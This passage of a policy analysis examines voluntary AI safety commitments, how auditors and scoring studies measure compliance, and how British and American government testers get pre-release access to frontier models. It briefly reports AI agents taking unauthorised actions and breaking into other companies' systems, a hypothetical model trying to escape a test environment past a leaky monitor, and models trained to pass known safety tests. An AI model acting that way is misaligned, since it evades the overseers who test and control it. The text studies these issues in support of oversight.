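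The other milestones are also loosely worded. "Minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum for all six companies or a separate one that each company writes for itself. If a board committee does not meet by the end of January, the company can say that it aimed to. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes these milestones as firm deadlines and says that the committees must meet, which is stronger than the White House's wording on the committees. The newspaper also mentions roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, which do not appear in the quoted passages.

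The milestones do not specify which models the auditor will examine, what access it will have, who may serve as auditor, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. They also add no penalty for missing a date and no procedure for changing one. Still, a defender of the Accord can fairly point out that the text had no dates at first and gained several within about nine weeks, without a new law.

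### Does the Accord place outside experts inside the companies?

Sanger (2026) reported that the Accord goes further than its 2023 predecessor in one respect. He wrote that outside experts would work within the companies while models are being developed and could raise the alarm if something went wrong. He compared them to the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites.

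The text does not support this. Its third layer provides for assessments by an external auditor or evaluator, and its other layers concern the company's own staff and directors. No clause gives an outsider a place in the development team or a right to warn the government or the public. Sanger notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed embedded experts in an essay a few weeks earlier. Sanger may have taken the proposal for part of the agreement, or people at the meeting may have discussed it without writing it down.

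Whether an auditor is embedded in the company affects how well anyone can later check the Accord. An embedded expert could watch a model during training and notice when the company ignores a warning, while an outside auditor may visit once a year and see only what the company has prepared. The Accord allows a company to embed its auditor, but a company that keeps its auditor at a distance does not violate it.

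### One clause, two opposite practices

The clause on outside auditors is the best one to test, because the credibility of the other layers depends on it. Each company is to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet this commitment through assessments of vastly different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but a simple example can show that she is right.

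Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder hires the consultancy that designed its monitoring system. The consultants spend a week interviewing managers and reading procedures, and look only at the controls against chemical weapons. Alder's lawyers review the draft. In a final report that stays confidential, the consultants tell the board committee that the controls operate as intended.

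Birch hires a laboratory that does no other work for it. The laboratory receives the model without its public safeguards and spends two months trying to get it to break out of a test environment. The laboratory then compares the monitoring system's alerts with the raw logs and finds that the system missed a third of the attempts. Birch delays the release, repairs the system and has the laboratory test it again. The laboratory publishes its findings.

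Both companies have done what the clause asks. Most professional auditors would say that Alder's consultants are not independent, since they are judging their own work. But the Accord does not define independence, and Alder can reply that the consultancy is a separate company with its own owners.

The words "as intended" also help Alder, because the intention is the company's own. If Alder designed its system to check one in every hundred of its agents' tasks, the system operates as intended when it leaves the other ninety-nine unchecked. The auditor can find that the system works fully as intended without asking whether one in a hundred is enough.

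Here is a version of the clause, limited to hacking for brevity, that Birch would satisfy and Alder would not:

> Before the company releases a model that outscores its earlier ones on a hacking test, or lets such a model work unsupervised inside the company, an outside evaluator will test whether the company's controls stop the model from entering computer systems without permission. The evaluator must not have designed, sold or operated those controls. It will receive the monitoring logs, the records of all known incidents and a version of the model without its public safeguards. Within 30 days of finishing, it will publish its methods, its findings and a list of anything it asked for and did not get. It may leave out only details that would help an attacker. If a control fails, the company will not go ahead until the evaluator has tested the repair. The company will publish its reasons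 before it replaces the evaluator or changes this commitment.

Alder now fails on several counts, because its consultants designed the controls, never received the model and published nothing. The new clause also covers whether the model gets into systems it has no permission to enter, instead of what the company intends. Several of the clause's requirements resemble Desai's proposals that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and report what they did not examine. She also proposes minimum qualifications and an independent review of the assessors' work, both of which this version lacks.

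Even so, a determined company could get around it. It could run only hacking tests so easy that no new model ever outscores an old one. It also still chooses and pays the evaluator. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that could not get a top rating for a package of loans went to a more compliant rating agency. The duty to explain a change of evaluator makes it harder to switch after a bad result, but a company can still choose a lenient evaluator from the start. More exact wording cannot solve this, because the company would still appoint the evaluator.

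### The case for loose wording

People who defend short, general agreements can cite Schuett and colleagues' finding that principles adapt better than rules. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them, so a test written into an agreement could soon be out of date.

The record since 2023 partly supports them. The first American text called for companies to consider what models could do with tools and connected systems, but it didn't prescribe a test. That wording is general enough to still fit the agents of 2026. A detailed procedure written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably have consisted of questions and answers, which would have missed a model that breaks out of its test environment.

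This is a good reason to leave the method open, but not the rest of the checklist. A rule that the evaluator must not have designed the controls does not become outdated when models improve, and neither does a duty to publish the findings. The rewritten clause specifies only what the evaluator must receive and report, not how to attack the model. The Seoul commitments show that companies will accept a similar division. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they have to tell the public and give their reasons.

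Another argument is that more companies will sign a text that asks for less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). A precise text would also have to resolve real disagreements. In 2023 Meta released some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so. Ee and O’Brien were not surprised that the commitments contained no common position on this. Desai, who wants stricter audits, concedes that smaller developers might not be able to afford them.

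The looser of these agreements, however, have not attracted more companies. Sixteen companies initially signed in Seoul, although they had to set thresholds, publish a framework by a fixed date and accept that they might have to stop a model. Six signed the Accord, which had no dates and no duty to publish. The comparison is rough, because the Accord grew out of a White House meeting of American executives while the Seoul summit sought signatures from several continents. But it gives little support to the idea that firm wording drives companies away. In September 2023 the White House extended the commitments to weaker models and, in the same round, more than doubled the number of signatories.

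The number of signatures is also a poor measure of success. Careful companies want their careless rivals to sign so that everyone bears the same costs. If Alder can sign without changing anything it does, Birch still spends money and two months on testing, while Alder can advertise the same commitment. Loose wording can therefore leave the companies that take the commitment most seriously worse off.

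A more persuasive defence is that the loose text is a first draft. The parties agree on the outline while they can and fill in the details as they learn, as they began to do in December. Whether this works depends on who fills them in. Under the Accord, the signatories write the standards at their own meetings, and each company chooses its auditor and decides what the auditor will see. Companies in that position can learn from experience and make the rules stricter, but they can also adopt their existing practices as the standard.

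## What counts as keeping a commitment

When a company says it has kept a voluntary commitment, it may mean only that it published the document it promised, or it may mean that it does what the document says. A critic can also ask whether the company acts this way because of the commitment, and whether anyone is safer as a result. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

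A developer may publish a commitment and then not keep it. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI's safety framework contained a commitment to share evaluation results.

A company can also do what it promised for reasons unrelated to the promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that all 16 companies they examined publicly describe what their models can do. The 2023 commitments call for this, but a company that wants customers would do it anyway.

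Even when a commitment causes a company to act, the action may not reduce the danger. The 2023 text asked companies to set up or join a safety forum, which could also share information about new risks. All 16 companies belong to a consortium run by the US centre, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that members share any sensitive information about risks there. A company that joined to keep its commitment has kept it, even if it never learned anything useful from the other members.

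Anyone can check whether a company published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it requires access to its staff and records. Showing that the commitment changed what the company did requires an estimate of what it would have done otherwise. The effect on risk is harder still to measure, because it depends partly on disasters that did not happen. Most measurements so far therefore rely on what companies have published.

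### How Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 commitments

The 16 companies are the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text, and judged every company on each one, making 480 judgements in total. They used only what the companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship at that date.

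Two of the researchers judged each case independently and had to give a source and a quotation. They agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or about 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments. This supports the complaint about vague promises, since the two had worked on the same text for months and still disagreed that often.

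The score for the commitment on model weights, for example, depends on three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to people whose jobs require it.

Anthropic received a point for security because it described measures meant specifically to protect model weights, such as a rule requiring two people for sensitive actions. It received another because it mentioned an insider risk programme in its safety framework. It got no point for limiting access because it discussed tools for managing access in the framework but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67 percent, for this commitment.

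OpenAI and Microsoft also scored 67 percent, but each lost its point on insider threats, so companies with equal scores can have different gaps. Some of the judgements are debatable. Google received the point for limiting access because it allows access only to staff who need it for business purposes. The short justification for that point does not mention weights either, so a stricter judge might have refused it, and a more generous one might have given it to Anthropic too. Each such decision changes a company's score on this commitment by 33 percentage points and its overall score by about three.

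### The results

On average, companies met 53 percent of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent.

The weakest result was for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The detailed results give an average of 22.9 percent, and the difference appears to come from how Palantir was scored. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, and the score tables give it full marks because it has no frontier weights to protect. Changing its score to zero lowers the average to 17 percent. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing that showed how they protect their weights.

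Palantir's case also shows a weakness in the overall scores. The researchers gave companies full marks on the four indicators about marking AI-generated images and sound if their flagship models produced neither. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's overall score, as much as Apple earned in total. The average score for this commitment was 92 percent across all companies, but about 84 percent among the eight whose models produce images or sound.

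The overall score also weights every indicator equally. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for people who report flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. The White House text doesn't give it more weight.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged about 45 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

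These two patterns largely overlap, because six of the seven early signatories belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average of the companies that signed later, so there is little sign that early signing matters apart from membership. Membership itself earned companies up to two points, for sharing information with competitors and for joining a forum that passes on information about risks, but that explains at most seven of the roughly 33 percentage points between members and non-members. The members are also mostly large companies that build the most advanced models, and they have more to report and more people to write the reports. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

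### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have broken the commitment, or kept it and said nothing. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for internal red-teaming because it did not say whether they covered misuse, social risks and national security.

Silence is often not a breach, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company can also have good reasons for silence, since describing in detail how it protects its weights may help a thief. The low score on weights therefore reflects what the public can know more than how well the companies guard their models. But the need for secrecy cannot justify all the zeros. As Wang and colleagues note, a company that pays people to report flaws has every reason to advertise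 it, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment.

A point can be as misleading as a zero, because the researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did something else that worked against them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. To weigh the good against the bad, the researchers would have needed a standard that the White House never supplied.

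Since companies control what they publish, they control part of their score. Wang and colleagues regard this as fair because each company had the same chance to make its case. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done to meet each one, although they don't treat the page as proof. If every signatory had kept such a page, the researchers could have spent more of their time checking the companies' claims instead of searching for them.

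### Why the scores cannot show that the commitments worked

The study measures signatories once, about 17 months after the first of them signed. It has no data on what they did before signing or on what similar companies did without signing, so it cannot show that the commitments changed what companies do.

The researchers' evidence includes things companies did before they made the promise. The researchers used an AI search tool to find additional documents and asked it what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, months before any company had signed. Cohere received the point for external red-teaming because it took part in a public exercise in August 2023. It didn't sign until September, so the promise cannot have caused it to take part, even though the exercise matches what it later promised.

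The researchers asked whether companies' conduct matched the commitments, so it is a mistake to cite 53 percent as the effect of the commitments. The effect could be close to zero if companies mostly promised what they already did, or larger than the scores suggest if companies improved their security and kept the details secret. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months what they have done about each commitment, partly so that the public can see whether anything changed.

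The scores are also out of date. They cover the period when the companies' flagship models included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, before agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. A company that scored well in 2024 may have become careless since, and Apple may have caught up. The main later reviews do not show whether either has happened, because they grade a different agreement and mostly look at what companies promise instead of what they do.

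### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are simpler to test because the safety frameworks were due by February 2025. There are 20 signatories, the original 16 companies and four that joined later. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only four companies had published such a framework as of September 2024.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list of who has published one, titled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The table compares an early edition, apparently from the weeks after the summit, with the list as of December 2025.

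| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework on the early list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Only a draft on the early list; final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Missing from the early list, published by December 2025 | Nvidia |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks across its AI models | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

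About half of the signatories met the deadline, and 12 of 20 had a framework by the end of the year. The deadline seems to have had some effect, because the number of frameworks rose from four to ten in the five months before it or shortly after. The four that existed by September 2024 are harder to credit to the Seoul text, since some were older than the summit.

Even this simple test requires judgement. IBM summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both separately from the six companies that published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment, so it must include IBM and Samsung among them. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but also companies from France, the United States, South Korea and the United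 Arab Emirates.

A company that has not published a framework may still have one. Mistral signed the EU code of practice, which requires the most advanced developers to give the European AI Office a framework. If Mistral builds models that fall under this duty, officials may be able to read a framework that the public cannot. Mistral would still have broken its Seoul promise to publish one.

### What the published frameworks contain

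Under the Seoul text, a framework also had to contain risk thresholds and a commitment to hold back models that exceed them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On a strict reading of the commitment, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories published what they had promised.

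Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against a much longer list of practices, with 65 weighted criteria derived partly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. They checked whether a framework commits the company to each practice and in how much detail, but not whether the practice is well designed. They gave higher scores for firm wording such as "we will" than for tentative wording such as "we may consider".

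The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere last with 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, although the credibility of an outside test depends on this.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies against a deliberately ambitious standard, most of which the Seoul commitments did not require. The median score of 18 percent therefore does not mean that companies kept 18 percent of those commitments. Low scores are to be expected in an industry that only recently began to write such documents. Still, a company could reach 54 percent, three times the median, by copying the best provision from its competitors on every criterion.

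SaferAI also had a stake in one result because it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check whether they were too lenient.

Eight companies appear in both studies. Their scores show how much depends on what one measures.

| Company | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments, to the end of 2024 | Detail and firmness of the safety framework, 2025 |
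|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The first column measures how many fairly easy questions a company could answer with public evidence, and the second measures how closely the company's own rules resemble those of a mature, dangerous industry. Because these are different measures, the lower scores in the second column do not show that compliance collapsed within a year.

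The ranking of companies also depends on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, which also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Both scores can be right, because a company can write more detailed promises than a competitor and still have a worse safety record.

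### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A dispute over one of Google's models concerned when a promised report is due. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They complained that the public had been using the model before being able to read how Google had tested it.

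Google had said in the spring that the March version was an experimental release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published the card before then. In response to the letter, Google said that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul.

Google has a fair defence under the Seoul text, which calls for public updates but sets no date for a report on a particular model. Stelling and colleagues also found no commitment to publish evaluation results in the version of Google's own framework that they graded, which dates from later in 2025. xAI, by contrast, had made such a commitment.

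The critics have a better case under the 2023 commitments, which Google had also signed and which call for a report on each major public release. Within days, people with free accounts could use the new model. They may have taken the word "experimental" as a warning to expect errors, but the label did not reduce the number of people who could misuse the model. If a company can postpone its report by calling a model experimental, it can release its most capable model to millions of people and still claim that the report is not yet due.

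The parliamentarians complained that Google had not shown its safety work in time. Google replied that it had tested the model, which may be true but does not answer that complaint. Without a report, outsiders had only Google's word that it had run the tests and that the results were good enough for a release.

### What it would take to measure drift

To tell whether an agreement is getting weaker, someone has to apply the same questions to the same companies at several dates. Stelling and colleagues designed their rubric for this purpose and intend to keep it fixed. Their own method has changed before, though. In SaferAI's first round, in 2024, the graders considered all of a company's public documents, but in the second they looked only at its framework. If a company's score fell between the two rounds, the change of method could fully explain it.

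Reviewers' questions also have to be specific enough to show when a company has weakened its promise. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues report that the final version of August 2025 had dropped them. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. A reviewer who asked only whether the framework mentions thresholds would have missed the change, since METR still counts xAI among the companies that have thresholds.

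A fixed rubric becomes outdated. Questions written for chatbots are of little use for assessing agents that work unsupervised for hours. Graders can score new questions separately so that the old score remains comparable. Companies may also learn to write for the graders, adopting firm phrases that change nothing in practice. To detect this, reviewers would have to go into the companies and check a sample of the answers.

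Repeated scores show a change but not its cause. For that, one needs a comparison group of companies that did not sign. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the average scores of the signatories at an earlier and a later date, and *N*₁ and *N*₂ those of the companies outside the agreement. The estimated effect of the agreement is then

(*S*₂ − *S*₁) − (*N*₂ − *N*₁).

Suppose the signatories fall from 60 to 50 percent while the other companies fall from 40 to 20. The formula gives −10 − (−20) = +10, which suggests that standards were falling everywhere and the agreement slowed the fall, although the signatories' decline alone would seem to show the agreement failing. If the other companies had stayed at 40 percent, the result would be −10, and the critics would have a much stronger case.

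This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. That is doubtful, because companies choose whether to sign, and careful ones may be more willing to. Suitable comparison companies are also scarce. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed in Seoul nor published a framework, but they operate under different laws and serve different customers from most signatories. Companies that signed late may be a better comparison. Apple could be used for the year before it joined the 2023 commitments, but it is only one company.

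California and the European Union now require frameworks from large developers, which makes voluntary commitments harder to assess because a company that keeps its framework up to date may be obeying the law instead of honouring a pledge. Reviewers can still reconstruct the years before these laws from archived web pages. Wang and colleagues published all 480 scores with their reasons, sources and search scripts, so another team could apply the same 30 indicators to what companies had published before July 2023 and to what they publish now. To assess the frameworks, the team would need every old version, including the one that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

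## Government testing that depends on a company's consent

Anyone who grades published frameworks has to rely on what a company says its models can do. Government testers can examine the models themselves, sometimes weeks before the public can use them. This *pre-deployment access* depends on the company's consent, because neither UK AISI nor the US centre has the legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

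### How the access works

The UK AI Security Institute published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* after about a year of testing, explaining what it needs from companies. The institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide. Outsiders rarely know that amount before a release unless the developer tells them, so a company influences which models get tested even before it hands one over.

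The institute asks for two versions of the model. One is the version customers will use, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. The other, called *helpful only*, lacks that training and tries to do whatever the tester asks. The institute also wants to switch the surrounding safeguards on and off, and to train the model further on particular tasks, as a determined attacker might.

If the customers' version refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester cannot tell whether the model is incapable of explaining it or the safeguards are blocking the answer. If the helpful-only version gives an expert answer, only the safeguards keep users from getting it, and the tester should attack them as hard as possible. If the helpful-only version can't give a useful answer either, weak safeguards matter much less.

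Testers do not always get this much access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) reported that they were usually limited to sending prompts through an online interface, with no chance to inspect the training data. UK AISI also asks to talk regularly with the company's own evaluators and to see their test results, so that it can compare them with its own.

Testers can find out more when they have more time. The institute planned three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next.

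| Tier | Methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Some work by hand, including new attacks on the safeguards | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Extensive attacks by experts, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

A model that causes concern at every tier could easily take more than a month to test. But the company sets the launch date, and if it supplies the model ten days before launch, the government in effect has time only for the light tier. To save time, UK AISI writes its tests and a draft of its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that even small changes to a model can override its safety features, so a company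 could have one version tested and release another that behaves differently.

UK AISI and the companies both have secrets to protect. The institute uses code names for the companies and for each pre-release test, and only staff on a named list can see the material. In return, it wants companies to promise not to log its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them safely, and that model would then pass without being safer in general.

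The company normally sees the results before the public does. The institute aims to report to the company before release, while there is still time to fix a flaw, and the company then decides whether to release the model. The institute does not reveal its full methods to the company, and it was still working out how to share findings that touch on national security.

### Advice and the power to stop a release

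UK AISI does not claim to certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young for that. Its findings are advice, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to the American centre either.

The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this with medicine regulation, where companies help design the standards but a regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. It concluded that testing is only meaningful if the government can refuse approval. That seems too strong, since a company will often fix a flaw once someone has pointed it out. The conclusion is much more plausible when the fix would take months, because advice is then easiest to ignore.

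The American government can force a company to suspend a model, but its testers do not have that power. In June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer because it would have been hard to comply otherwise, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Officials had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Lutnick lifted the order less than three weeks later (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)).

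The US centre belongs to the same department and seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The centre could only advise, and those who could block the model did not have to seek or follow its advice.

### The British record

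In the spring of 2024, three of the four developers had still not given Britain the early access they had promised. Part of the delay may have come from the British side, because the institute was very new. According to one of the AI Security Institute's progress reports, the responsible department employed a single AI researcher in June 2023, and the institute had just passed 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Still, an institute with a right to access the models could have set a date, whereas this one had to wait until the companies were ready.

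By the end of its first year, however, UK AISI had carried out several tests before release. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reported that the institute had evaluated more than 30 models by August 2026 and had found major safety gaps in every leading one. Its testers found more than a dozen flaws in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in 2025.

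Companies and testers both have reason to tell such stories, which make the companies look careful and the testers useful. But the companies' technical documents give the stories some support. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, but none from the US centre. A developer that wanted only government approval would have no need to publish its own weaknesses or credit the people who found them.

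In these cases the testers depended on the company for the model, but the company also benefited, because an outside team with specialists in biological weapons and hacking found problems that the company's staff had missed. Access can continue without a law as long as both sides gain.

#### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners. The model has relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had not given UK AISI access before the release, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. In June a minister had told the House of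 Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Mythos and Fable (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It had said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to exclude the institute, but nobody confirmed this.

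Anthropic seems more likely to have excluded UK AISI because the institute was foreign than because of its earlier test results. In August, the institute's testers had caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, and a company might prefer to keep such critics away from its next model. But OpenAI, which the same tests had embarrassed, still let the institute examine GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. The Indian Express also reports a letter in which UK AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic would not have needed to exclude every foreign organisation to punish one critic.

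Whatever its reason, the company broke no British law by withholding the model and did not have to justify itself to the British public. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

#### The American request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried.

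A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is compatible with the British test of Astra if the American review finished in time. An American review need not prevent a British one, but it takes up the weeks before the launch. Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can use it like any other customer, but still needs the developer to supply the version without safeguards.

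The request meant that Britain needed the American government's permission as well as the developer's. In April 2024 the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's announcement. In principle, that gave Britain a second way to reach an American model if a developer hesitated. In September 2026, however, the American government was itself asking developers to wait. Britain could pass a law making testing a condition of selling a model there, but that law could not force the American government to let an early copy leave the country.

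On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the White House and both companies did not immediately answer questions about it. That month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear from his statement whether Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5.1.

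The reversal is good news for the testers, but it gave them no right they had lacked in September. Narayan acknowledged this when he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Other countries had drawn the same lesson from the summer's export controls. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's AI safety institute, said that the controls had unsettled national institutes, and delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted Washington to share relevant information sooner next time (Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

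### The American record

The US centre made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Within a week, the Commerce Department's announcement had disappeared from its website (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026)). White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on testing, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

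President Trump's signing of that order on 2 June strengthened the officials who wanted security to count for more in the tests, especially the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Some other officials in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum published around the same time named the officials responsible for AI threats and left out the centre.

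The same article reported that the following week, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. The centre continued testing without making its findings public. As a civilian agency, it had been able to share results with outside researchers. Analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took over more of the work.

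The voluntary framework for hacking tests that the order required was ready on time in August, Stanciuc reported, but its text remains secret despite attempts to obtain it. In September, prominent organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for its release (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But in November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

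Officials may have good reasons to keep some details of the testing secret. Publishing the exact tests could help a developer prepare its model for them, or show attackers which abilities the government fears most. But officials could withhold those details and still publish how long a review lasts, which version of the model a company supplies, and what happens after a bad result. As long as they publish none of this, outsiders cannot tell how demanding a review is.

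#### A centre without a permanent head

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. He had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director.

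The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear political considerations could affect decisions on dangers such as biological weapons, or that officials could tone down findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

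Some of these findings are better supported than others. The vacancy and the missing publications are easy to confirm, and members of Congress had been asking about the publications since August. The claim about informal reporting relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The Associated Press did not describe any case in which someone had altered a finding.

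The companies' behaviour does not quite fit the fear that industry wants a weak tester. Shortly after the June order, OpenAI called for the centre to have more money and responsibilities, and it urged officials to preserve the centre's power. OpenAI may have acted out of public spirit, but it may also have preferred scientists it had known for years to security officials who might delay its launches. Either motive would lead it to defend the centre against the White House.

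### Money, staff and publications

| | UK AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million a year from a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | In July 2026, less than a third of the British institute's total |
| Permanent head | Yes | No, as of November 2026 |
| Assessments of models | Published one of Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Public reports halted since June 2026 |
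| Can demand a model or stop its release | No | No |

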